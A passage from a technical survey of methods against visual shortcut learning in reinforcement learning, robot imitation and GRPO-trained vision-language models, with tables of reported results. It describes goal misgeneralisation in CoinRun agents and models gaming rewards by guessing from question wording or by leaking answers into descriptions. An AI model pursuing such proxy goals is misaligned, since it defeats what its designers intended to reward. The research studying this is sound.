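The DeepMind Control generalisation tests change only the picture, keeping the robot and its task the same. The agent trains for 500,000 steps in one scene. The tests then randomise the colours of the robot, floor and background, or put a video behind the robot, with an easier and a harder version. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, from July 2026, compares ten methods on these tests, using five runs each. The table shows the paper's results for six of the methods, averaged over five tasks.

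| Method | Main idea | New colours | Easier videos | Harder videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Small shifts only | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SVEA | Strong distortion with clean targets | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| TLDA | Distortion that spares sensitive pixels | 867 | 819 | 389 |
| PIE-G | Encoder pretrained on photographs | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | Saliency maps guide training | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | Separate task-relevant features | 924 | 900 | 703 |

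Strong distortion helps on these tests: SVEA beats DrQ by about 270 to 340 points in every column. T2RD, the paper's own method, came first in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test. SGQN has the best average on the harder videos, mainly because it scored 739 on the walking task, compared with 444 for T2RD.

T2RD splits each representation into two halves, called content and style, and gives the policy only the content. One loss trains the content of a distorted image to match that of the original. A second loss combines the distorted image's content with the original's style and requires the result to match the original's full representation. If the content still held the distorted colours, they would conflict with the original style and raise the loss. A third uses the content and the agent's action to predict the next step's content, which should remove details that do not help prediction.

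The paper acknowledges that this can fail when the task depends on style, such as when a robot must recognise terrain by its texture. A clock like Sonic's would cause the opposite problem. Its digits would often survive the distortion and they change predictably, so both the matching and the prediction losses would tend to keep the clock in the content.

Much of T2RD's advantage over SVEA comes from training with both random convolution and random overlay, while SVEA's scores in the table come from random overlay alone. The paper also tests five of the older methods with both distortions. The table shows average scores on the harder videos for two tasks, spinning an object with a finger and swinging up a pole. The middle column gives the older methods' original scores and T2RD's score with random overlay alone.

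| Method | Original version, or overlay alone for T2RD | With both distortions |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 366 | 502 |
| SVEA | 364 | 621 |
| TLDA | 224 | 390 |
| SGQN | 683 | 671 |
| BiT | 463 | 546 |
| T2RD | 492 | 779 |

T2RD outscores SVEA by 415 points on these two tasks. Giving SVEA the same pair of distortions cuts this lead by about three-fifths, to 158 points, which is a fairer measure of what T2RD's three losses contribute.

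The resemblance between training and test explains much of the difference between random convolution and overlay in T2RD's results, but not the whole benefit of combining them. Averaged over three tasks, T2RD with random convolution alone scored 925 on new colours and 284 on the harder videos. With overlay alone it scored 845 and 609, and with both it scored 935 and 818. Adding random convolution to overlay therefore raised the score on the harder videos by about 200 points, even though random convolution alone did poorly on them.

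The choice of settings may have helped T2RD too. On the finger task with harder videos, it scored 833 when the two distortions were equally likely, as in the main results, but 459 when overlay made up 10% of the batches and 703 when it made up 90%. The paper tested these alternatives in the same scenes as the main comparison, so if those scores guided the choice, the headline result partly reflects tuning on the test scenes.

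SVEA's averages are within two points of those in Huang and colleagues' 2022 paper, which suggests that the newer paper reused published scores. In that case, T2RD was the only method in the comparison tuned in 2026.

Five runs are also too few to rank methods that score close together. In one changed scene of a simulated peg-in-box task, T2RD averaged 129 (standard deviation 91) and SGQN averaged 111 (standard deviation 3). The paper reports this as a win for T2RD, but the standard error of T2RD's average is about 41, so chance could easily produce a lead of 18.

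### Sparing the pixels that the policy uses

If strong distortion damages learning by covering what the agent needs, it seems sensible to leave those parts alone. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, developed a method called TLDA for this purpose. It alters a small area around each pixel $(i,j)$ and measures how much the policy's action probabilities change, relative to the change in the image:

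$$K_{ij} = \frac{D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_{ij}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)}{d(o_{ij}, o)}.$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the altered image, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $d$ measures the difference between two images. The method leaves pixels with an above-average $K_{ij}$ unchanged and distorts the rest. It recalculates $K_{ij}$ throughout training, so the protected area changes as the policy does.

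Yuan and colleagues compared TLDA with protecting random patches, which slowed learning on some tasks, so it matters which pixels a method protects as well as how many. They reported that TLDA had the best score in 7 of 10 combinations of task and test, using five runs. TLDA does less well in the July 2026 comparison, where it beats SVEA in only three of ten combinations in the results for new colours and the easier videos, even though SVEA distorts the whole image.

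TLDA can also reinforce shortcuts, because it uses the current policy to identify the important pixels. If the policy relies on Sonic's clock, changing the clock changes the policy's actions, so the clock gets a high $K_{ij}$ and TLDA leaves it clear. Enemies that the policy ignores get low values, so TLDA distorts them, which gives the agent even more reason to use the clock.

A rule that distorts only the inputs with below-average sensitivity amplifies whatever preference the policy already has, as the earlier example with two numbers shows. Training without distortion ended with a weight of 0.3 on the true input $x$ and 0.7 on its copy $z$. The sensitivities equal these weights, so the rule distorts $x$ and protects $z$. With noise on $x$ alone, the best weights become 0 on $x$ and 1 on $z$, and the test error rises from 0.98 to 2. If the weights had started the other way round, the same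 rule would have reduced the error from 0.18 to zero.

In a real image, both the clock and the enemies might be above average. The method would then protect both, leaving the shortcut as useful as before. Information from outside the policy could prevent this. ViSaRL, another method in the July 2026 comparison, uses saliency maps made by people. It scored no better than SVEA on average, at 870 against 878 on four tasks with new colours, and 748 against 820 with the easier videos. But these tests contain no planted cue for people to point out, so they are unlikely to show this advantage of human guidance.

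### Going right instead of seeking the coin

Recolouring what an agent sees cannot remove every shortcut. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on *CoinRun* levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

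The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because many coins lie in the agent's path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game and found that it got the moved coin 59.1% of the time. A program that chose randomly among rightward moves and jumps got it 55.5% of the time. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

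Recolouring the training images leaves the coin at the right-hand end of every level, so going right earns as much reward as before. Hiding the coin in some images could make matters worse, because the agent would still be rewarded for going right without seeing it. Swapping neighbouring features, as CLOP does, would rarely move the coin far. Mirroring the picture and exchanging the left and right controls would stop "go right" from working, but the coin would still be at the far end of the level.

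The training levels also varied in appearance and layout, and the agents still learned to go right. This is indirect evidence against recolouring as a remedy, since recolouring is meant to add the same kind of visual variety. A direct test would train one group of agents with random convolution and another without, always with the coin at the end, and then move the coin. It would also compare both groups with a program that ignores the coin. Random convolution might make the end wall harder to recognise, but an agent can keep moving right without recognising it.

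Changing the levels themselves does work. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test. In those levels, running past the coin loses reward, so the reward distinguishes the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

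The amount of variation needed depends on the game. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese randomly within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Random convolution during training would recolour the line but leave its shape mostly intact, making yellow an unreliable guide, so it should push the agent toward the red line. That is an improvement only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. If the designer wanted it to seek yellow objects, the distortion would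 train it to pursue the wrong goal, and the training reward would be the same in both cases.

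## Tests on robots

Real cameras add noise, blur and missing pixels that simulators usually leave out, so a policy that works in simulation can fail on a robot. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues proposed *domain randomisation* as a remedy. They reasoned that if simulated scenes vary enough, the real world looks like one more variation. They trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects accurately enough for a robot arm to grasp them. The simulator supplied the correct locations, so the network learned from labelled examples rather than from reward.

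Many newer robot policies learn by imitation, copying recorded actions as OREO did in Atari games. Their results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because a distortion that helps imitation could still disrupt an agent that learns by reward. An imitating policy doesn't estimate future reward, so distorting an image can't make its training targets noisy. It usually doesn't collect its own data either, so a confusing image can't end an episode early.

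### A humanoid trained in two stages

Sun, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See That*, trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs, step onto platforms and cross gaps. The robot used a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view instead of its colour. A "teacher" policy learned from reward in simulation, using the exact height of the ground at 693 points around the robot. A "student" policy, which saw only depth images, then controlled the simulated robot and learned to copy the actions the teacher would have taken. Only the student trained on distorted images, so the paper tests distortion in imitation learning, although the walking skill came from reward.

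The distortions copy the faults of a real stereo camera, which calculates depth by comparing two views. It returns no depth where the views don't match, as often happens beside the edge of a step. Sun and colleagues rendered both views and kept a pixel only if

$$|d_{\text{left}} - d_{\text{right}}| < \tau\, d_{\text{left}},$$

with $\tau$ between 0.05 and 0.20, leaving holes elsewhere. They also added noise that grows with distance, smooth noise patterns, a very mild random convolution, scale errors of up to 10% and small shifts of the camera. The superficial feature here is the cleanness of simulated depth, since a policy could come to rely on crisp step edges that a real camera doesn't deliver.

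Training combined the distortions with two extra losses. One was a feature-matching loss like the one Lee and colleagues added to random convolution. The other kept the encoder from producing the same output for every image.

To compare versions, the team recorded about two hours of real depth images and trained a second network to make simulated images resemble them. They used this network only for testing. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

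| Version | Success in simulation with realistic depth (%) |
|---|---|
| Slight noise only | 43.0 |
| Distance-dependent noise, clipping and cropping | 58.0 |
| Standard domain randomisation | 62.0 |
| Full method without the two extra losses | 86.0 |
| Full method with a simpler teacher | 82.0 |
| Full method | 98.9 |

The simpler teacher used one value network for all terrains instead of a separate output for each kind, and likewise a single network to judge whether its movements looked natural. This change alone lowered performance by 17 points, although it is unrelated to the student's images.

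A narrower test is to remove one group of distortions at a time. Success fell by 8.5 points without the holes, by 6.8 without the distance-dependent noise and by only 2.0 without the random convolution. The losses from the six removals add up to 27.7 points, about half the difference between the first and last rows of the table. The distortions may partly substitute for one another, so removing one does less harm while the others remain.

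Another version learned directly from depth images through reinforcement learning and succeeded 54.0% of the time. The comparison didn't include a matching version trained on clean images, so it doesn't show whether distortion helps with this kind of training.

On the real robot, the full method succeeded in 88 of 90 trials with no further training. It completed all 15 trials in each of five conditions, including staircases of more than 30 steps, and 13 of 15 when descending outdoor stairs. Sun and colleagues suggest that descending is harder because the robot gathers momentum and the edge of a step hides the next foothold. This explanation is plausible, but two failures in 15 trials could easily be due to chance. A second humanoid with a different camera climbed stairs successfully in all 15 trials.

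These trials tested the policy against real sensor faults, delays and ground contact all at once, which the simulated comparison could not do. But they did not include a student trained on clean images, so the evidence that distortion helped comes only from simulation.

### A mask computed from depth

*DeGuV* used reinforcement learning to train an agent on images that were shifted, blended with unrelated pictures, and varied in contrast and hue. The agent controlled simulated robot arms in four tasks, including lifting a cube and opening a door, and was tested in scenes with new textures, colours and brightness.

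A small network computes a mask from the depth image and applies it to both the original colour image and its distorted copy. The colour changes don't affect the depth image, so they can't alter the mask. In one lifting example, the mask left 16% of the image visible in both an easy and a hard test scene. MaDi, which computes its mask from the colour image, left 76% visible in the easy scene and 54% in the hard one.

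The paper reports returns, not success rates. The agent's return averaged 311 across the training and test scenes, compared with 200 for MaDi and 196 for SVEA. In the hardest scenes, the agent kept 80% of its training return, while the five other methods kept 24% to 34%. Each result comes from three random seeds, and some varied widely. For lifting in the hardest scenes, for example, the mean return was 227 and the standard deviation was 135.

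SVEA also trains on strongly distorted images, so its poor results suggest that distortion alone was not enough for these scenes. But *DeGuV* differs from SVEA in its mask, depth input and added contrastive loss, and the paper doesn't test the agent with each of these removed in turn. It doesn't remove any of the distortions either, so their contribution is unknown.

The researchers also ran the trained agent on a real Franka arm that had to lift a cube. The mask kept the gripper and cube visible, much as it had in simulation. This was a demonstration, and they reported no success rate, number of trials or comparison with another method. They reduced noise in the real depth images with smoothing and hole-filling filters. The humanoid results suggest that this filtering matters, because policies trained on nearly clean depth images did badly on realistic ones.

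### Decoys in the wrist camera

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut that comes from how people demonstrate tasks. When a person guides a robot arm towards an object, that object fills the view of the camera on the robot's wrist, so a policy that imitates the demonstrations can learn to reach for whatever fills that view, without using the instruction.

To break this link, they inserted a plausible extra object, or decoy, into the recorded wrist images. They placed it away from the gripper's path, without covering the target, so the recorded action remained correct. TLDA, the task-aware method tested on simulated robots, protects the pixels that the current policy is sensitive to. The decoy's placement depends instead on the recorded path and the instructed target, so a shortcut that the policy has already learned does not affect which pixels are protected.

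The policies started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, and learned by imitation from 500 demonstrations. A real two-armed robot then had to put a named object into a named container in 50 new layouts, each with six objects and three containers. In another 50 trials, a distracting object appeared in a wrist camera's view.

Liu and colleagues also measured reliance on shortcuts separately from success, using edited inputs. Some edits should leave the action unchanged, such as adding a decoy away from the path. Others should change it by a known amount, such as moving the target. If $o$ is the original input, $e(o)$ the edited one, $a^*$ the correct original action and $\Delta a^*$ the required change, the two measures are

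$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \pi(e(o)) - \pi(o)\rVert}{\lVert a^*\rVert}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle \pi(e(o)) - \pi(o),\, \Delta a^*\rangle}{\lVert \Delta a^*\rVert^2}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ gives the predicted action. $R$ uses the first kind of edit and measures unwanted movement, while $S$ uses the second and measures how much of the required change the policy makes. After limiting both to the range from 0 to 1, the *GroundFscore* combines them as

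$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores its input never responds when it shouldn't, so $R = 0$, but it also never responds when it should, so $S = 0$ and the score is zero. A policy with $R = 0.2$ and $S = 0.5$ scores about 0.62.

| Training | Success in 50 layouts (%) | Diverted by the distractor (%) | GroundFscore for vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 42 | 68 | 0.28 |
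| Twice as many demonstrations | 48 | 66 | 0.29 |
| Noise, cropping and dropout | 44 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Decoys placed anywhere | 40 | 50 | 0.38 |
| Decoys away from the path | 52 | 36 | 0.51 |
| No wrist camera | 26 | 12 | 0.16 |
| Full method | 84 | 20 | 0.62 |

The decoys weakened the shortcut, reducing diversions from 34 of 50 trials to 18. More demonstrations of the same kind had little effect on it, because the target fills the wrist view in those too. Removing the wrist camera reduced diversions further, but the robot picked the instructed object in only 48% of a separate set of trials, compared with 88% after ordinary training.

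The effect on success is less certain. The rise from 42% to 52% means success on five more layouts out of 50, and each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The full method combines decoys with detailed captions and relabelled recordings of random or failed movements, and the team tested all eight combinations of these three changes. Adding decoys raised success by 10 points in three of the four comparisons and by 16 in the other, which makes a real benefit more likely. In a simulated benchmark, removing decoys from the full method lowered success from 58.2% to 49.8% in cluttered, randomised scenes unlike those in training, but only from 73.4% to 72.6% in clean scenes.

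Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore predicted failures in the shortcut tests better than ordinary success did, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.31 respectively. One weakness of the visual score as a test of this method is that it adds decoys much like those used in training. The real distractor trials are better evidence that the policy learned something more general.

### Leaving the image intact

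*When Listening Becomes Easier* introduces *task scrubbing*, which tackles visual shortcuts inside the network. The policies again learned by imitation. During training, an added classifier tries to identify the task from the network's visual features. The classifier learns to minimise its error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, while training pushes the visual part of the network to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} - w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

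where $w$ sets the strength of the effect. The visual features must therefore help to predict the action while making the classifier fail.

A real two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target. In training, purple cups always went left and green cups right. In a second version, the demonstrations for the left target also had a blue towel in the background. The researchers then tested the robot with the cues swapped. SmolVLA-V1 is a version of the SmolVLA robot model with an older vision-language network.

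| Cue | Model | Success with swapped cues, before and after scrubbing (%) | Followed the cue, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 77.5, 95.0 | 0, 2.5 |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5, 87.5 | 17.5, 0 |
| Cup colour and background | SmolVLA | 47.5, 92.5 | 27.5, 0 |
| Cup colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 |

Each figure covers 40 trials of a single trained policy, so the results don't show how much training runs vary. In simulation, they sometimes varied widely. When the camera angle was the cue, scrubbing stopped $\pi_{0.5}$ from following it in two of three runs, but in the third the policy still followed it about 90% of the time. Average success in the familiar setting also fell, from 66% to 45%. The researchers chose $w$ partly by its results with swapped cues, which a designer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't do.

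Linear probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. The researchers wanted only to stop irrelevant cues from being the easiest way to choose an action, not to remove all of this information. They conclude that scrubbing keeps changing how the network encodes the cue during training, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide than the cue.

Placing a decoy requires knowing the target and the gripper's path, while scrubbing requires task labels and has been tested only with pairs of tasks. Scrubbing also depends on the robot getting the task from another source, here the instruction. In *Sonic*, a classifier trained to read the clock could use the obstacles instead if the two always matched, so scrubbing might weaken both signals. The tests of the two methods used different shortcuts and different robots, so their scores don't show which method works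 better.

### Separating distortion from the rest of a method

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how misleading it can be to credit distortion alone with the results of a method that has several parts. They altered the viewpoint, background and image quality of recorded robot movements, then trained one encoder to represent the movement and another to represent the visual conditions. The policy learned by imitation and also had to predict the first encoder's representation of the next few images.

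One comparison policy was trained on the same altered recordings, but only to copy actions. In the original simulated scenes, it succeeded 82.0% of the time and the full method 81.6%. When the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise were changed, it succeeded 38.2% of the time and the full method 69.1%. Most of that 31-point difference must come from the encoders and prediction, because both policies were trained on the altered images. With sensor noise alone, the difference was 62 points.

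Kim and colleagues tested a real robot with the training pairings of target colour and viewpoint swapped. With the full method, the robot followed the instruction 80.2% of the time, against 29.7% with ordinary imitation, and was never seen to perform the task previously paired with the viewpoint. The test did not include a policy trained on the altered recordings alone, so the improvement could come from the altered images, the new training objectives or the two together. Separating these effects on hardware would take four policies, one for each combination of the two changes, and testing each one takes far longer on a robot than in a simulator.

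### Masks around crop rows

*CA-Cut* (Mamo and Choi, 2025) used masks to train a network for robots that drive between rows of corn, where leaves often block the camera. The network learned from 1,030 labelled images rather than by reward or imitation. It marks three points in an image: where the rows seem to meet in the distance, and where the left and right rows reach the image's edges. A separate controller can steer from these points.

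During training, the researchers covered each image with ten black squares. They placed some at random and the others near random points along a crop row, each offset by a random amount. The table gives the average distance between predicted and correct points over five training runs, in pixels of the original 1280-by-720 images. All versions also used colour changes, blurring and mirroring.

| Masks in training | Average error (pixels) |
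|---|---|
| None | 31.4 |
| Ten placed at random | 25.0 |
| Five near the rows, five at random | 19.8 |
| Ten near the rows | 22.6 |

Unlike the decoys, these masks are meant to hide what the task depends on. In the linear theory, hiding the true feature makes a model rely on whatever else predicts it. That does less harm here because a row is long, and its visible parts still show where the hidden part runs. The shift was also large, with a standard deviation of 100 pixels in a training image 320 pixels wide. Halving the standard deviation raised the error to 24.2, so masks tightly aligned with the rows had little advantage over random ones.

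Mamo and Choi chose the mask settings and the final version of each network using the same images on which they reported the errors, so the errors are probably somewhat lower than they would be in a new field. Those images came from the later part of the recordings that supplied the training images.

They did not drive a robot with the network, partly because the dataset lacks the tilt readings that an existing controller needs. An average error in pixels cannot show how often a robot would hit the crop. A controller might cope with a steady error of 20 pixels, but a single error of 600 could steer the robot into a row. The network trained with random masks made at least one such error, on an image taken from far to the left, with neighbouring rows in view. A robot that steers badly would see more images like this, and each bad prediction could make the next image harder to interpret. A field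 trial would test whether the masks prevent that if the same robot drove the same rows with networks trained with and without them.

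## Tests on vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, some robots followed a cue in the picture instead of the instruction. Vision-language models that answer questions about pictures can make the opposite mistake. If training rewards only correct answers, a model can learn to answer from the wording of the question and ignore the picture. For example, it can answer "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture and usually be right.

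In *Sonic*, the shortcut and the relevant features were both in the image, so a distortion could damage one more than the other. In these tests, the shortcut is in the text and the true feature is in the picture. In the linear theory, hiding the true feature strengthens the shortcut, so simply training on distorted pictures could make the problem worse. Two of the methods below use distorted pictures less directly.

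### How GRPO compares answers

Most of this work, including the jigsaw training described earlier, uses *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes $n$ answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

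Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It limits each change as PPO does, but needs no network to estimate values. If 3 of 12 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 12 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

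A lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful reading of the picture, and GRPO reinforces every token of both.

### Describing the picture first

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 273,000 questions about charts, documents, diagrams and everyday scenes. After ordinary GRPO, the model often wrote short, uninformative reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. One test question showed a plot of shipment sizes and asked how many shipments contained exactly 56 boxes. The model wrote that it needed to look for the number 56, then answered 1. The correct answer was 0.

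Their remedy is to have the model describe the undistorted picture, then reason, then answer. To check the description, the language part of the same model tries to answer the question from the description alone, and a correct answer earns a small extra reward. A description that leaves out the plotted values would usually fail this check. The model could pass by putting the answer in the description, so the checking prompt includes an instruction to reject descriptions that contain reasoning or conclusions.

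| Training | MathVista (%) | MathVision (%) | MMStar (%) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| GRPO with descriptions | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |

In a smaller experiment, models trained only on charts scored 59.0% on MathVista with GRPO, 62.6% when they also had to write a description, and 64.6% with the extra reward. These gains depended on a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. When the penalty was weak throughout, the model wrote its reasoning in the space for the description and left the reasoning section empty. When it was strong throughout, the model eventually produced long, meaningless text. Starting with a strong penalty and gradually reducing it avoided both problems.

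The scores are stronger evidence that writing a description helps than that the model had been taking a shortcut. Xia and colleagues identified the shortcut by reading the model's outputs, but a model that looked at the shipment plot and misread it could also have answered 1. Writing a description might help such a model too, by giving it notes to work from. Asking the same questions without the pictures would show how many the model can answer from the wording alone.

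### Sampling answers from noisy pictures

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses distorted pictures to obtain more varied answers. For each question, the model writes six answers from the clean picture and six from a copy with random noise added to its pixels. GRPO then compares all twelve rewards as one group. The update raises or lowers the probability of each answer given the clean picture, even if the model wrote that answer from the noisy copy.

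Suppose that all six clean answers are correct but only three of the noisy ones are. The model would learn nothing from the clean answers alone. In the combined group, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes the misreadings caused by noise less likely when the model sees the clean picture. This is almost the reverse of Igl and colleagues' selective noise injection, in which the agent acted without noise and the noise was added during the update.

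Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model answers correctly from a noisy picture, its reasoning may also be more robust. But a model can also answer correctly without needing the picture, and GRPO reinforces that answer just as strongly. Rewriting the multiple-choice training questions to require free-form answers made such guesses less likely to succeed.

The update becomes less reliable when the model would rarely give the noisy answers while looking at the clean picture. The noise level $\alpha_t$ therefore falls during training:

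$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(t-\gamma)/t_{\max}}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the starting level, $t$ the current training step, $t_{\max}$ the total number of steps, $\gamma$ the midpoint of the fall and $\lambda$ its steepness. Without this schedule, accuracy on held-out questions from the training dataset dropped from 54.9% to 43.9%.

The table gives average accuracy on five other benchmarks, four on mathematics with pictures and one on visual perception. GRPO and NoisyRollout used the same total number of answers per question.

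| Model size | Training questions | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | NoisyRollout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2,100 in geometry | 53.3 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| 7 billion | 6,400 in school mathematics | 53.3 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| 32 billion | 2,100 in geometry | 62.6 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| 32 billion | 6,400 in school mathematics | 62.6 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

The gains over GRPO are small but repeatable. Across four random orders of the geometry questions, the smaller model gained between 1.2 and 2.0 points, and the table shows the largest gain. Sampling 20 clean answers instead of 12 raised the GRPO average only to 57.3%. Making the clean answers more random also worked less well than using noisy pictures, so the benefit does not come from variety alone.

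On HallusionBench, the perception benchmark, the untrained model scored 71.2% when it answered directly but 64.6% when it had to reason first. NoisyRollout raised the score with reasoning to 72.1%, compared with 69.8% for GRPO. Much of the improvement therefore recovered accuracy the model had lost by reasoning first.

The choice of distortion mattered a great deal. Cropping and rotation often removed information needed to answer the question, so the answers earned no reward and training broke down. The best starting noise level was 500 on the scale used. At 550, accuracy on the geometry test set fell to 39.6%, and at 600 training failed completely. Liu and colleagues report these comparisons on the same benchmarks as the main results, which may therefore be slightly optimistic if the benchmark scores guided the choice of distortion.

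They also tried a version closer to the methods in earlier sections, updating the model on the same picture, clean or noisy, that it had seen when it produced each answer. This version did not meaningfully improve on GRPO. They tried few settings, but the result is consistent with the prediction that degrading the picture does little to stop a model from relying on a shortcut in the question.

### Rewarding the difference a mask makes

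Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to errors in reading the picture. Their method, PAPO, covers a random 60% of the picture's patches and rewards the model when this changes its predictions. If $q$ is the question, $o$ the answer, $I$ the picture and $I_{\text{mask}}$ the masked copy, training maximises

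$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. The model writes its answer while looking at the intact picture, then calculates how likely that answer would have been with the masked one.

Suppose the answer can only be 8 or 6. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.9 with the intact picture and 0.5 with the masked one, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.37. If it answers from the wording alone, the two probabilities are equal and the divergence is zero. This term therefore distinguishes answers based on the picture from guesses based on the wording, even when both are correct.

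Wang and colleagues trained models on about 39,000 questions. The table shows the average of nine test scores. The *reference penalty* keeps a model close to its original version. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops this penalty and skips questions for which the model's answers are all correct or all wrong.

| Model size and algorithm | Without the PAPO term (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
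| 7 billion, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| 3 billion, GRPO without the reference penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| 7 billion, GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| 3 billion, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| 7 billion, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |

The largest gain, in the last row, is misleading because the 7-billion-parameter DAPO model had collapsed late in training. About three-fifths of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain with ordinary GRPO came from a single counting benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Without the reference penalty, PAPO raised the same model's average from 57.9% to 59.2% on tests that depend heavily on the picture, but lowered it from 64.0% to 63.3% on the others. That pattern makes sense, since some questions in those other tests describe in words much of what the picture shows.

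Wang and colleagues also tested NoisyRollout on the 3-billion-parameter model. They call its results inconsistent because four of the nine scores fell, but each fell by less than a point. Its average score of 50.6% was slightly higher than PAPO's 49.9%, and using both methods together gave an average of 51.9%.

### How the PAPO term fails

The divergence has no upper limit. If the probability of 8 with the masked picture fell from 0.5 to 0.001 in the example above, the divergence would rise from 0.37 to about 5.9, although the model would read the intact picture no better than before. Training can therefore keep increasing this term by making the predictions for masked pictures more extreme. Because the same weights handle intact pictures, this can also damage the predictions for those.

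With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed and its average fell to 34.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02 and began to insert unrelated words into its reasoning. As a model collapsed, its predictions spread over more possible tokens, for both intact and masked pictures.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on this spread, called *entropy*, for both kinds of picture. This prevented the collapse at 0.02 and gave the 61.7% in the table, while strengthening the reference penalty instead gave 60.4%. Penalising entropy only for masked pictures delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. At 0.04, training failed even with the penalty on both kinds of picture.

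Masking 60% to 80% of the picture worked best. A completely black picture led to a smaller gain and faster collapse, perhaps because a model can tell a black picture from a normal one without reading its contents. Wang and colleagues rejected pixel noise because it leaves objects recognisable. NoisyRollout needs objects to stay recognisable, since a model that can't recognise anything in the noisy picture rarely produces a correct answer.

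### When to seek sensitivity

PAPO trains a model to respond differently when a mask hides part of the picture. The feature-matching loss that Lee and colleagues used with random convolution trains a network to respond the same way when colours change. These aims are compatible if the mask hides relevant details and the recolouring changes irrelevant ones. The GroundFscore from *PerturBot* measures both behaviours.

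Penalising or rewarding the wrong reaction to a changed image could make a shortcut worse. If training penalised differences between a model's answers to intact and heavily masked pictures, a model that ignored pictures would incur no penalty. If training rewarded a robot for reacting to the colour of the walls, the robot would learn to rely on that colour.

Invariance is the better aim when the shortcut is in the picture and the designer can change it without changing the correct response. If the shortcut is outside the picture and the mask hides information needed for the answer, sensitivity is better. But training for sensitivity doesn't control which part of the picture the model uses. The Sonic agent already relies entirely on the image, and if it acts on the clock, covering the clock will change its actions, which PAPO's term would reward.

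Wang and colleagues also tested how models handle irrelevant images by adding images of pure noise to text-only questions. Models trained with PAPO did about as well as the comparison models or better, so learning to depend on images had not made them easily distracted by meaningless ones.

### When a video model stops using the order of events

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tracked a shortcut during training, since final scores do not show when one appears. Xu used a GRPO-style method to train Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about videos. The test had 640 multiple-choice questions, with five options each, about the order of actions and events. The model answered each question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames in random order. Xu measured how often the answer stayed the same, treating a high rate as a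 sign that the model was not really using the video.

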